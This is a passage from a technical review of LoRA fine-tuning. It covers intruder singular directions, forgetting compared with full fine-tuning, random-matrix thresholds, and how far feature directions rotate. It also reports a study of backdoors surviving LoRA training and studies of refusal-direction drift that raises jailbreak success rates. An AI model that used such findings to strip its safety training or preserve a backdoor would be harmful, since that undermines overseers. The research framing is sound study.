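- **Training only B.** When Shuttleworth and colleagues froze A with all its singular values equal to 1 and trained only B, the number of intruders fell sharply.

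A's singular values explain the result for B. If they are all 1, BA has the same singular values as B. Training A too can concentrate much more of the update in one direction. For example, if A and B each have singular values of 3 and 1 and their strong directions line up, BA has singular values of 9 and 1.

Four variants of LoRA also produced intruders in RoBERTa. AdaLoRA gives some matrices more rank than others, LoRA+ trains A and B at different learning rates, and VeRA trains only scaling factors around fixed random matrices. PiSSA, which starts from the leading singular vectors of W, produced many intruders. At rank 64, the variants tended to have very few intruders.

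The share of layers with intruders also depends on the base model. Xie and Alanwar applied the same test, with ε = 0.5 and k = 10, to their rank-256 adapters, which all used the same training recipe. They found intruders in 0% of layers for OLMo-2, 8–17% for Qwen and Llama, 45% for Mamba and 91% for Mistral. They attribute the spread to differences in how strong an update each matrix can absorb before an intruder appears.

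### Shrinking intruders reduces forgetting

Forgetting here means losing abilities that a model had before fine-tuning. One measure of it is the rise in the model's prediction error on text like its original training data. For RoBERTa models trained at various learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with this error. For LLaMA2-7B, the correlation was weaker, at 0.59. Neither model showed a statistically significant correlation between the number of intruders and accuracy on the new task.

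A correlation could arise simply because longer or more aggressive training increases both quantities. To test for causation, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest intruder in each matrix, with singular value σ and directions u and v, and changed the weights to

W + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ.

Setting λ to 1 leaves the model unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder dimension entirely. The table gives the results at λ = 0.3, which removes 70% of the dimension's strength. Both columns are percentage changes relative to the unmodified fine-tuned model.

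| Model and task | Rank | Task accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | −1.6% | −50.6% |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 1 | −8.3% | −14.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 16 | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 256 | −4.3% | −12.8% |

Shrinking the intruder dimension reduced forgetting in every case, sometimes with almost no loss in task performance. The loss was large for the rank-16 mathematics model and the rank-1 entailment model, where the intruder dimension evidently carried part of what the model had learned. Milder shrinking was safer. For example, at λ = 0.7, the rank-8 model for duplicate questions forgot 33.2% less with no loss of accuracy.

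These results show that intruders cause some of LoRA's forgetting, but other parts of the update may contribute too. The test reduced forgetting by about half at most, although it changed only one intruder per matrix.

As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank an original singular direction of similar strength in each RoBERTa matrix, and forgetting increased. This control is weak because one would expect shrinking a direction learned in pre-training to cause damage. Shrinking an equally large part of the update that was not an intruder would have better tested whether the intruder's direction matters or only its size.

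To control for the size of the LoRA update, Xie and Alanwar amplified it either in the layers where they predicted intruders or in the other layers, and matched the total Frobenius norm. They measured forgetting by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. In Mistral, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they amplified the layers with predicted intruders, and to 39 when they amplified the others. The difference was much smaller in Qwen and Llama, where amplifying the layers with predicted intruders did about 1.5 times as much damage as amplifying the others. The total size of the update cannot explain these gaps, although layers can differ in sensitivity for reasons other than intruders.

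Halving the learning rate had a similar effect. In Mistral, the share of layers past the point where intruders appear fell from 91% to 27%. Fine-tuning raised the model's perplexity by 1.12 instead of 4.71, and its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 64.6% to 68.8%. Halving the rate made little difference in Qwen, which had few intruders at the original rate.

### Whether LoRA forgets less

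Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared the two methods on LLaMA2-7B before anyone had described intruders. They trained the model on code or mathematics, either by continuing pre-training on up to 20 billion tokens or by fine-tuning on questions with answers. They measured learning as the share of HumanEval Python problems or GSM8K math problems solved, and forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on three tests of common sense and science. After 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the Python problems and averaged 54.5% on the three tests. The model trained with rank-16 LoRA solved 16.2% of the Python problems but averaged 63.5% on the tests.

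A model that changes less will forget less, so it is fairer to compare models that have learned about the same amount. For code, the table pairs rank-256 LoRA with the full fine-tuning result closest to it in task score. In continued pre-training on mathematics, LoRA stayed well below the best full fine-tuning score, so that row compares LoRA and full fine-tuning after 20 billion tokens. The last row compares two models with equal general scores.

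| Training | LoRA: task score | LoRA: general score | Full: task score | Full: general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pre-training | 22.4% | 61.7% | 21.8% | 59.9% |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.8% | 63.1% | 49.7% | 44.6% |
| Mathematics, continued pre-training | 20.2% | 61.6% | 29.3% | 61.8% |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 62.5% | 59.9% | 64.1% | 59.9% |

In "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less", Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA can offer the better trade-off between learning and forgetting for code, and full fine-tuning the better one for mathematics. The title's claim about forgetting did not always hold. On a broad mixture of chat and other tasks, full fine-tuning caused slightly less forgetting than LoRA after two epochs, and LoRA caused less only after longer training.

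Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA also forgot less than full fine-tuning in RoBERTa when both reached about the same accuracy on the new task. At high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, attribute part of the disagreement to the choice of learning rate. Biderman and colleagues had used the rate at which each method learned best. Liu, Wang and Zhang reproduced the earlier result that way, then compared the methods over a range of rates. For every LoRA model in their GPT-2 experiments, some fully fine-tuned model had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning also had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting when they trained LLaMA2-7B on mathematics. These results depended on using the same optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as in pre-training. They suggest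 that full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate can provide much of LoRA's apparent protection against forgetting.

Other comparisons are mixed. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) taught new facts to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using LoRA and full fine-tuning separately, until the model had learned almost the same number with each. On medical questions, the model trained with LoRA lost 50.4% of the answers it had previously known, against 46.5% with full fine-tuning. On three other question sets, the methods differed by no more than about 1.5 percentage points. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other parameter-efficient methods, and LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three, it caused the most, after the selection procedure had chosen an unusually high learning rate.

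Forgetting less can also be a disadvantage. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that a backdoor often survives later LoRA training on a harmless task, while full fine-tuning is more likely to overwrite it. It argues that low rank alone does not explain when a backdoor survives.

### Training on several tasks in a row

Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task. After that, performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA at every rank than with full fine-tuning, and it fell fastest at the lowest ranks. Each new task added its own intruder dimensions. Merging also relaxes the rank limit, because six rank-8 updates can add up to a change of rank 48.

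Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, found the opposite. After training on four tasks, BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa, had lost an average of 19.9 points of accuracy on earlier tasks with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. But the LoRA models had also learned less. Their final average accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning.

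Differences in set-up could account for this. Pandey applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices in each attention layer, and used a learning rate of 0.00002 for both methods. Shuttleworth and colleagues adapted all the linear layers except the embeddings, and their settings imply a rate of 0.00015 for rank-8 LoRA. Biderman and colleagues recommend a rate for LoRA about ten times that for full fine-tuning, so Pandey's LoRA models may have barely changed. Forgetting also dropped sharply when Pandey froze more than about 95% of the parameters, even without LoRA. *GeRe* (2025) likewise found less forgetting with LoRA over 15 tasks when it adapted only the query and key matrices. In both studies, LoRA left most of the model's matrices unchanged, which is a much stronger restriction than low rank.

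### How LoRA can forget less and still disturb the top of the spectrum more

Forgetting depends on how much a model's outputs change on ordinary text, while the intruder count depends on a few leading directions in each matrix. A simplified example shows how the two can come apart. Let W be a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with spectral norm 1, and compare two updates:

- A LoRA update has rank one and strength 2, with randomly chosen input and output directions. It is stronger than anything in W, so it creates a new top direction, which is an intruder. But a random input of length one typically has a component of only about 1/64 along the update's input direction, so its output changes by about 2/64, or 0.03.
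- A full fine-tuning update has 4,096 singular values, all equal to 0.05. By Weyl's inequality, it cannot move any singular value of W by more than 0.05, so it cannot add a dominant new direction. It nevertheless changes the output for every input of length one by 0.05.

The full update therefore changes the output more for a typical input, while the LoRA update changes the top of the spectrum more. For an input exactly along the LoRA update's input direction, the LoRA update changes the output by 2, compared with 0.05 for the full update. If ordinary text often produces activations with a large component along that direction, LoRA can cause more forgetting. A higher learning rate makes this more likely by strengthening the update, and sequential training does so by adding more such directions.

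Real full fine-tuning updates resemble the second case. In one attention matrix of LLaMA2-7B, Biderman and colleagues needed more than 1,500 of 4,096 directions to account for 90% of the update's squared Frobenius norm, yet fine-tuning hardly changed the attention matrix's singular values. They got a similar pattern by adding a little random noise to a random matrix.

In the example, the LoRA update has a smaller Frobenius norm than the full fine-tuning update (2 against 3.2), but the real updates that Xie and Alanwar compared were of similar size. Updates with the same Frobenius norm change the output by the same average squared amount over random inputs, whatever their rank. So which method forgets more depends on how strongly ordinary text activates the input directions that each update uses, and neither the rank nor the number of intruders determines that.

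## When a low-rank update creates a new dominant direction

A low-rank update can give a weight matrix W a new top direction even when the update is weaker than W's strongest existing direction. The threshold for this can be much lower than in Shuttleworth and colleagues' simple picture of how intruder dimensions arise, in which a random rank-one term is stronger than W's largest singular value. The formula for the threshold includes the strength of the update's leading direction and all of W's singular values, but not the update's rank.

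The mathematics predates LoRA. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, studied random data that varies equally in all directions except a few, where it varies more. They proved that the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix separates from the others only if the extra variance passes a critical value. With as many samples as variables, one direction needs more than twice the ordinary variance. They had no intuitive explanation for the critical value. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved a similar result for a low-rank matrix added to a large rectangular one with almost any distribution of singular values. Xie and Alanwar applied Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's formula to the weights of language models.

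### The exact equation

Take a square n × n matrix W and add a rank-one term θuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors and θ is the strength. Suppose the new matrix has a singular value λ that W did not have, with output direction x and input direction y. By definition,

(W + θuvᵀ)y = λx and (W + θuvᵀ)ᵀx = λy.

Let a = uᵀx and b = vᵀy, which measure how far the new directions lie along the added ones. Let pᵢ = uᵢᵀu and qᵢ = vᵢᵀv be the cosines between the added directions and W's own ith pair. Taking the component of each equation along that pair gives

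λxᵢ = σᵢyᵢ + θbpᵢ and λyᵢ = σᵢxᵢ + θaqᵢ,

and solving for xᵢ gives

xᵢ = θ(λbpᵢ + σᵢaqᵢ) / (λ² − σᵢ²).

Multiplying each xᵢ by pᵢ and adding them up gives a again. The same steps for y give b. The result is a pair of equations,

a = θ(bΦᵤ + aX) and b = θ(aΦᵥ + bX),

with

- Φᵤ = Σ pᵢ²λ/(λ² − σᵢ²)
- Φᵥ = Σ qᵢ²λ/(λ² − σᵢ²)
- X = Σ pᵢqᵢσᵢ/(λ² − σᵢ²).

Eliminating a and b leaves

(1/θ − X)² = ΦᵤΦᵥ.

Everything so far is exact. When Xie and Alanwar checked the equation on trained adapters, the new singular values satisfied it to within about 0.1%.

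The effect of an update depends on its directions u and v as well as its strength θ. If u and v are W's ith pair of directions, only one term in each sum is nonzero, and the equation reduces to λ = σᵢ + θ. However large θ is, such an update only strengthens an existing direction.

### Random directions give a threshold

Now suppose that u and v point in random directions unrelated to W, which mathematicians call generic position. Each squared cosine is then about 1/n. The products pᵢqᵢ are as often negative as positive, so X is close to zero. Both Φᵤ and Φᵥ become

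φ(λ) = (1/n) Σ λ/(λ² − σᵢ²),

and the exact equation becomes φ(λ)² = 1/θ². For a rectangular matrix, let n be the length of the shorter side and c the shorter side divided by the longer. The condition is then

D(λ) = 1/θ², where D(λ) = φ(λ)[cφ(λ) + (1 − c)/λ].

The directions u and v have dropped out, so anyone who knows W's singular values and the strength θ can solve for λ.

Above the old spectrum, D falls steadily towards zero as λ grows, so its highest value is at the spectrum's top edge. If 1/θ² is larger than that highest value, no λ above the spectrum solves the equation, and the update produces no separate singular value. One appears only when θ exceeds the threshold strength

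θ̄ = 1/√D(edge).

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi proved that this rule becomes exact as the matrix grows while the rank of the update stays fixed. If the update has several directions, each one stronger than θ̄ produces its own new singular value.

The threshold is lower when W has many singular values close to its maximum. In the extreme case, such as a rotation, all the singular values equal 1 and the threshold is zero. W then stretches every input equally, so even a weak update makes one direction stand out. For example, an update of strength 0.1 raises the largest singular value to 1.05. The threshold is positive when the singular values become sparse near the maximum.

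### A worked example

A large square matrix whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/n has singular values that fill the range from 0 to 2 and thin out near 2. For this matrix

φ(λ) = (λ − √(λ² − 4))/2.

At the edge, λ = 2, φ(λ) equals 1, so the threshold is also 1. For a stronger update (θ > 1), solving φ(λ) = 1/θ gives λ = θ + 1/θ, and the squared overlap (squared cosine) between the new direction and the added one is 1 − 1/θ².

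| Strength of the update, θ | Largest singular value afterwards | Squared overlap with the added direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

An update of strength 1.5 creates a new top direction with a singular value of 2.17, even though the update is weaker than the old maximum of 2. This is possible because the new direction combines the added one with small amounts of many old ones, and W itself supplies part of the stretch. The new direction and the added one have a squared overlap of 0.56, or an angle of about 42 degrees, so they match only roughly.

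The new direction also meets the usual definition of an intruder dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with even the old directions nearest the top of the spectrum is typically only about 0.07, far below the cutoff of 0.5.

### The threshold in trained adapters

To apply the rule to LoRA, Xie and Alanwar multiply a trained update by a scale s, so that s = 0 gives the original model and s = 1 the fine-tuned one. With γ = α/r, the leading direction of the scaled update has strength sγσ₁(BA). Setting this equal to the threshold gives the critical scale

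s* = θ̄/(γσ₁(BA)).

If s* is 2, the update would have to double before an intruder appeared. If s* is below 1, the fine-tuned matrix should already have one. The threshold θ̄ depends only on W, so it can be computed before training, but s* also depends on the update's strength at the end of training.

An actual matrix has finitely many singular values, so D is infinite at the largest one, σ₁, which would make every threshold zero. Xie and Alanwar therefore evaluate D slightly higher, at σ₁(1 + ε). Moving ε from 0.0001 to 0.03 changed the threshold by a median factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in five of their models and 3.4 to 4.3 in the other two. They had decided beforehand to reject the method if the median factor exceeded 10. They fitted nothing to the data, but the choice of ε can shift a prediction by about as much as the factor-of-two error they allow.

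In the main test, they scaled the update to each matrix in 18 adapters through 25 strengths and recorded the threshold, the first strength at which one of the ten leading directions was an intruder. This took 9,840 scans. Averaged over the adapters, 82% of the measured thresholds were within a factor of two of the predicted ones, above the 70% they had required in advance. Averages for individual models ranged from about 70% for OLMo-2 to about 99% for OLMoE. Six adapters that other people had trained with unknown recipes averaged 81%. In a later batch with eight more base models and three more tasks, the groups averaged between 80% and 96%.

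Guessing a single value for each adapter does just as well by this measure. Xie and Alanwar gave every matrix the median measured threshold of its own adapter, and 83% of these guesses were within a factor of two, because thresholds within an adapter are similar. But this guess requires running the scans that the formula is supposed to replace, and it does not distinguish between matrices in the same adapter. In the 14 adapters where only some matrices had intruders at the trained strength, the formula separated the two kinds with an average AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.5 for the constant guess. The AUC is the probability that a random matrix with an intruder gets a higher predicted risk than a random one without.

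The formula has a smaller advantage over the simpler condition that the update must exceed W's largest singular value. That condition put 71% of thresholds within a factor of two, but it ranked the matrices slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.72 compared with the formula's 0.66. Much of the formula's error came from matrices with a few isolated, very large singular values. When Xie and Alanwar set those values aside before locating the edge, the rank correlation rose to 0.90, but the predicted thresholds became too low. The geometric mean of the two versions' predictions was within a factor of two of the threshold for 98% of matrices. They chose this combination after seeing their own results, so its 99.7% score on the six outside adapters, which played no part in the choice, is better evidence.

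In 22 of 24 adapters, intruders also typically appeared at lower strengths than the formula predicted, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 in most models. Trained updates are evidently not in random position. Replacing 1/n with the measured squared cosines removed about half of the discrepancy, and allowing any of the update's directions to cross the threshold first removed most of the rest. A matrix can therefore gain an intruder before the update reaches the calculated strength, so θ̄ is not a safe limit.

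Another assumption is that the rank stays fixed while the matrix grows. This is doubtful for a rank-256 update to a matrix with 4,096 rows, but in practice the formula was about as accurate at rank 256 as at rank 16. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026), which treats gradient updates as low-rank additions to a random matrix, refers to a separate theory for updates whose rank grows with the network.

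### A new singular value without a new direction

Xie and Alanwar built artificial updates for about 24 matrices in Qwen2.5-7B to separate the effect of an update's strength from that of its position. For each matrix, all the updates had the same Frobenius norm, twice the threshold, so a concentrated update in a random position should cross the threshold at s = 0.5.

| Artificial update | Result |
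|---|---|
| Concentrated, random position | Intruder in every matrix, at a median scale of 0.500 |
| Concentrated, along W's leading directions | No intruder at any scale |
| Concentrated, along W's weaker directions | New singular value above the spectrum at a scale of about 0.5, but no intruder |
| Spread over 16 directions, random position | Intruders, at about three times the scale |
| Spread, along W's leading directions | No intruder at any scale |

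The update along W's weaker directions strengthens existing pairs, for which the exact equation gives λ = σᵢ + θ. A direction that W barely used becomes one of its strongest, but the intruder test does not count it because W already had that direction. The GPT-3 update that Hu and colleagues examined did something similar, with an amplification factor of about 21 for directions in which W was weak. An update can therefore have a low intruder count and still greatly change which directions dominate.

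A new singular value also does not show what the model has learned. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) describes a small attention model that learned to imitate a known target. Its value matrix gained a new singular value during training, but the new directions in its key matrix were perpendicular to the target.

### Concentrated and spread updates

In the Gaussian example, an update with a Frobenius norm of 1.5 crosses the threshold if it is concentrated in a single direction. If the same norm is spread evenly over 16 random directions, the update has a strength of 0.375 in each, and none of them crosses the threshold. So for a given total size, a lower rank makes a new dominant direction more likely. This makes the premise that a low-rank update changes few directions less reassuring.

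Full fine-tuning is an extreme case of spreading. Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data and for as many steps as their LoRA adapters. The updates spread their energy over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. Outside W's leading directions, the strongest part of the update had a median strength of 0.5% of the threshold for creating an intruder in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama. All 420 matrices were below their thresholds. Intruders appeared in 0.5% of the Qwen matrices and none of the Llama ones.

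Spreading probably explains only part of the distance. Dividing one direction's energy evenly among 385 directions makes each weaker than the original by a factor of √385, or about 20. Some of the rest may come from where the update falls, because ordinary training tends to alter directions that are already strong. Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured this in small networks that learned several tasks in a row. In one layer of an image classifier, the part of the matrix involving its leading directions held 11% of the entries but received 39% of the squared change. Xie and Alanwar's measure would not count changes within those directions towards the threshold.

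The count of 345 to 385 directions should be read with some caution. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) argues that such counts mean little without a comparison to random noise, since small random changes to every weight would also spread over many directions. Full fine-tuning also does not always spread its changes so widely. In *Behemoth* (2026), a single edit to a small model trained on synthetic data changed its matrices mostly along fewer than 40 of 256 possible directions, even though every weight could change.

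How strongly LoRA updates are concentrated in a few directions depends partly on the optimiser. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) compared optimisers at rank 128. With AdamW, which Xie and Alanwar used for all their adapters, single updates had nearly the full permitted rank, but most of their energy was in a few directions. Muon, an optimiser that evens out the singular values of each step, can spread the energy more widely.

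The effect of rank depends on the training recipe. Xie and Alanwar found that the share of Mistral-7B matrices with intruders rose from 49% at rank 8 to 91% at rank 256, whereas Shuttleworth and colleagues found that intruders disappeared at high ranks. The learning rate probably explains at least part of the disagreement. Both groups set α to twice the rank, but Shuttleworth and colleagues lowered the learning rate proportionally as rank rose in their RoBERTa experiments. Xie and Alanwar kept it fixed, and the leading direction of their Mistral updates grew with rank from 0.72 to 1.14 times the median threshold.

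The strength of an update affects whether it creates intruders, even when its rank stays the same. For rank-64 adapters on Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the usual scaling factor α/r with α/√r raised the share of matrices with intruders from 1% to 66%. For rank-256 adapters on Mistral, a 32-fold increase in the learning rate raised the share from 0% to 100%.

### A cap on the strength of the update

Forgetting starts at about the same adapter strength as intruders do. Xie and Alanwar scaled up 16 adapters until the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text exceeded 1.5 times its original value. The strength at which this happened was typically about 1.4 times the adapter's median threshold, and the two strengths had a rank correlation of 0.86. With one Llama adapter, whose median threshold was 1.74, perplexity was 7.2 at the trained strength, 13.7 at twice that strength and 15,562 at four times.

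Scaling an adapter strengthens everything in it, so this correlation does not isolate the effect of the new directions. The earlier test at equal Frobenius norm is better evidence. Mistral's perplexity reached 9,340 when Xie and Alanwar amplified the matrices past their predicted thresholds, but only 39 when they amplified the others. Matching the norms pushed some of those other matrices past their own thresholds, so the test may understate the difference.

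If crossing the threshold causes forgetting, a developer could prevent some of it by keeping updates below the threshold. Xie and Alanwar propose lowering α only in layers where the leading direction would otherwise exceed 70% of θ̄, so that it should end training at that level. This requires estimating how strong an update will become, which they do from one earlier training run.

On the rank-256 Mistral adapter, the cap reduced the rise in perplexity by 62%, from 4.71 to 1.77. Ordinary LoRA also lowered the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 62.6% to 53.4%. The capped versions scored about 58%, recovering roughly half of the loss, and did at least as well as ordinary LoRA on the new mathematics task.

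The controls weaken the case for this rule. A uniform reduction in α with the same average strength did about as well as separate caps for each layer. Halving the learning rate, which had limited the rise in perplexity to 1.12, did better than either and gave a HellaSwag score of 59.0%. Similarly, *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-evaluated ten LoRA methods and found that plain LoRA often matched or beat its variants when each had a well-chosen learning rate.

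The threshold may be more useful for deciding which models need gentler training. Qwen2.5-7B was mostly below its thresholds, so Xie and Alanwar expected gentler training to help it little. The cap left the rise in perplexity almost unchanged, at 0.34 instead of 0.35, and halving the learning rate reduced it only to 0.14. When they raised Qwen's layers towards their thresholds, perplexity rose by 0.99. A developer could find a good setting for either model by trying several learning rates, but the threshold could make some of those runs unnecessary. Xie and Alanwar did not test whether the estimate of an update's final strength carries over from one model family to another, so it is unclear how widely this would work.

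Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, instead clip the update's singular values during training, at a chosen quantile of W's singular values. They report better task performance and less forgetting than with ordinary LoRA. In the Gaussian example, the threshold of 1 lies at about the 61st percentile of W's singular values, so clipping below that would keep randomly placed directions from becoming dominant. The percentile would differ for real matrices. Wi and Park's theoretical argument concerns the update's Frobenius norm, which does not depend on how the energy is distributed across singular values, so it does not explain why limiting the largest singular value in particular should help.

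### Changes below the threshold

An update below the threshold can still change a model's behaviour. In the Gaussian example, W turns a typical input of length one into an output of length about one. An update of strength 0.9 creates no new singular value above the spectrum, but for a unit input along v it adds a vector of length 0.9, almost as long as the original output. If v is a feature direction that later layers use, those layers receive a very different signal.

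Forgetting can also occur without a new dominant direction. In the example layers that Kallel and colleagues examined, 77% to 89% of the leading subspace survived each new task, yet the networks forgot earlier ones. Undoing the part of a later weight change that involved the outlying directions, which were mostly the strongest ones, improved performance on earlier tasks in 16 of 18 comparisons. Blocking such changes during training reduced the image classifier's forgetting from 54% to 28% of what it had gained on each task, while blocking the same number of ordinary directions reduced it only to 51%. The experiments used ordinary training rather than LoRA, but they show that changing how a matrix uses its existing strong directions can be enough to damage what it has learned.

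Xie and Alanwar measured perplexity, mathematics and common sense, but not refusal, so their experiments do not show whether a capped update would preserve a model's safety training, or whether the same cap would make safety training less effective. An update could stay below the threshold in every matrix and still remove refusals if harmful requests strongly activate its input directions. W's singular values alone cannot rule this out, because they do not show which activations harmful requests produce.

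## How far feature directions move in the activations

When a feature direction is a difference between average activations, a short calculation gives an upper limit on how far one weight update can turn it. The limit depends on how strongly the update acts on that difference, not on rank or a spectral gap. The limit is looser when many layers change at once. In two chat models, LoRA fine-tuning turned the refusal direction by 27 to 44 degrees.

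### A bound for one adapted matrix

Researchers often compute a feature direction by running a model on two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests. They average the activations for each set at a chosen layer and token, then subtract one average from the other to get the direction d. If the activations are the outputs of a matrix W, then d = Wδ, where δ is the difference between the average inputs to W for the two sets.

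Suppose that fine-tuning changes only this matrix. Its inputs stay the same, and so does δ, so the new difference is

d′ = (W + ΔW)δ = d + ΔWδ.

If ΔWδ is shorter than d, the angle θ between d and d′ satisfies

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔWδ‖ / ‖d‖.

For example, suppose d has length 10 and ΔWδ has length 2. The tip of d′ then lies on a sphere of radius 2 around the tip of d. The angle between d and d′ is largest when d′ is tangent to this sphere. The sine of that angle is 2/10, so the direction can turn by at most about 11.5 degrees. If ΔWδ is parallel to d, the direction doesn't change. If ΔWδ is longer than d, the sphere surrounds the origin and d′ can point in any direction.

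The same bound applies to matrices that write into the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Here d also contains contributions from earlier layers, but the update still adds only ΔWδ.

Unlike Wedin's theorem, this bound needs no spectral gap, because it compares the matrix's output for one fixed vector before and after the update. In the earlier narrow-gap example, the update turned the top direction of diag(1, 0.95) by 31.7 degrees. But that matrix shrinks no vector by more than 5%, so the same update can turn a mean difference by at most about 6 degrees.

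The rank of ΔW affects how far a feature moves only through the length of ΔWδ, which is at most ‖ΔW‖‖δ‖. A rank-one update reaches this maximum if its input direction lies along δ, but typically reaches only about 1/64 of it if that direction is random in 4,096 dimensions. A low-rank update therefore moves a feature much less than this maximum only if training leaves the update poorly aligned with δ.

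### Training aligns updates with their inputs

There is a theoretical reason to expect good alignment. In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) argue that for a network's activations to change noticeably however wide its layers are, the spectral norms of each weight matrix and its update should scale as √(outputs/inputs). For square matrices, both norms should stay roughly constant as the width grows.

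The argument starts with a gradient step on one training example:

ΔW = −ηghᵀ,

where h is the matrix's input, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, and η is the learning rate. This update has rank one, and its input direction is h itself, so ‖ΔWh‖ = ‖ΔW‖‖h‖. The update has the largest effect that its spectral norm allows on exactly the input that produced it. On other inputs the effect is generally smaller.

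A step on a batch averages many such terms, and Yang and colleagues assume that the terms do not cancel. They checked this in small image classifiers with 300 units per hidden layer. The updates had a stable rank below 10 even for large batches, and their alignment with the inputs did not fall much.

Small changes to individual weights can change the activations a great deal. In the analysis by Yang and colleagues, the entries of an n by n update are smaller than those of the initial weights by a factor of about √n, or 64 at a width of 4,096, but the two matrices have spectral norms of the same order.

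LoRA's first step is less well aligned with h, because it leaves A's random input directions in place. At rank 16 in 4,096 dimensions, the update's input direction has a cosine of about 1/16 with h. Once B is no longer zero, the gradient for A is (Bᵀg)hᵀ, and every row of A moves along h. So low rank can delay the alignment but does not prevent it. Training that treats harmful and harmless requests differently probably aligns the update with δ, since δ is the average difference between their inputs.

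The theory describes how quantities grow with width and leaves out constant factors, so it cannot predict an angle for a given model. The experiments also used small networks, not pre-trained language models.

### Changes accumulate over layers

When fine-tuning also changes earlier layers, δ changes too. If Δδ is that change, then

Δd = ΔWδ + WΔδ + ΔWΔδ.

The single-matrix bound covers only the first term. The second term is the original matrix applied to the change from earlier layers, and the third is the update applied to that change. Yang and colleagues use the same expansion to follow activations through a network.

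If a matrix preserves the length of its input, an update of spectral norm 0.02 can turn a mean difference by at most 1.1 degrees. Across 32 such matrices in a row, the total can reach 37 degrees if every update turns it the same way, but at most about 6.5 degrees if the updates push in unrelated directions. Real updates are unlikely to be unrelated, because they are all trained to reduce the same loss.

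The rank limit also loosens with depth. A typical 32-layer model has 224 main matrices, with four in the attention part of each layer and three in the feed-forward part. At rank 16, LoRA can use 3,584 pairs of input and output directions across them. Two matrices per layer write directly into the residual stream, so their updates can supply up to 1,024 output directions in a stream that is often 4,096 wide.

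The other 160 updates are inside the layers, where they change which tokens a head attends to or which hidden units are active. Because these steps are nonlinear, the original output matrices can then spread the changes into many more directions. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) remarks that the change in activations may have an effective rank well above r. The rank limit rules this out for one matrix with fixed inputs, but it can happen once several layers change.

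### How far the refusal direction turns

The refusal direction is a difference of this kind between harmful and harmless requests, and removing it from a chat model's activations can stop the model from refusing. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked this direction while training LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue. They used rank-8 LoRA on the attention matrices for ten epochs and recomputed the direction at every layer.

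The feature direction rotated fastest in the first epoch and more slowly afterwards. In the two Llama models, the rotation tended to increase with depth. In Qwen, it was largest in the middle layers, though it was also large in the deep layers. The attack success rate, averaged over plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, rose from 6–19% to 61–71%.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured angles and lengths after training Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions in turn. They used rank-16 LoRA on the attention matrices and merged each adapter before starting the next task. In a second version, they mixed in 500 safety examples, which paired harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers. They took the direction at layer 16 in Mistral and layer 12 in Llama. The table gives averages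 over three task orders.

| Model and training | Cosine with original direction | Angle | Length of d | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1 | 0° | 2.89 | 52.1% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 0.737 | 43° | 2.08 | 69.6% |
| Mistral, tasks and safety examples | 0.718 | 44° | 2.44 | 1.0% |
| Llama, original | 1 | 0° | 2.77 | 5.8% |
| Llama, tasks only | 0.891 | 27° | 2.43 | 38.3% |
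| Llama, tasks and safety examples | 0.827 | 34° | 2.51 | 1.2% |

These averages imply that training on the tasks alone changed d by about 68% of its length in Mistral and 45% in Llama. Changes of that size can rotate d by at most 43 degrees in Mistral and 27 degrees in Llama, so the directions turned about as far as they could have, even though the weight updates were low-rank.

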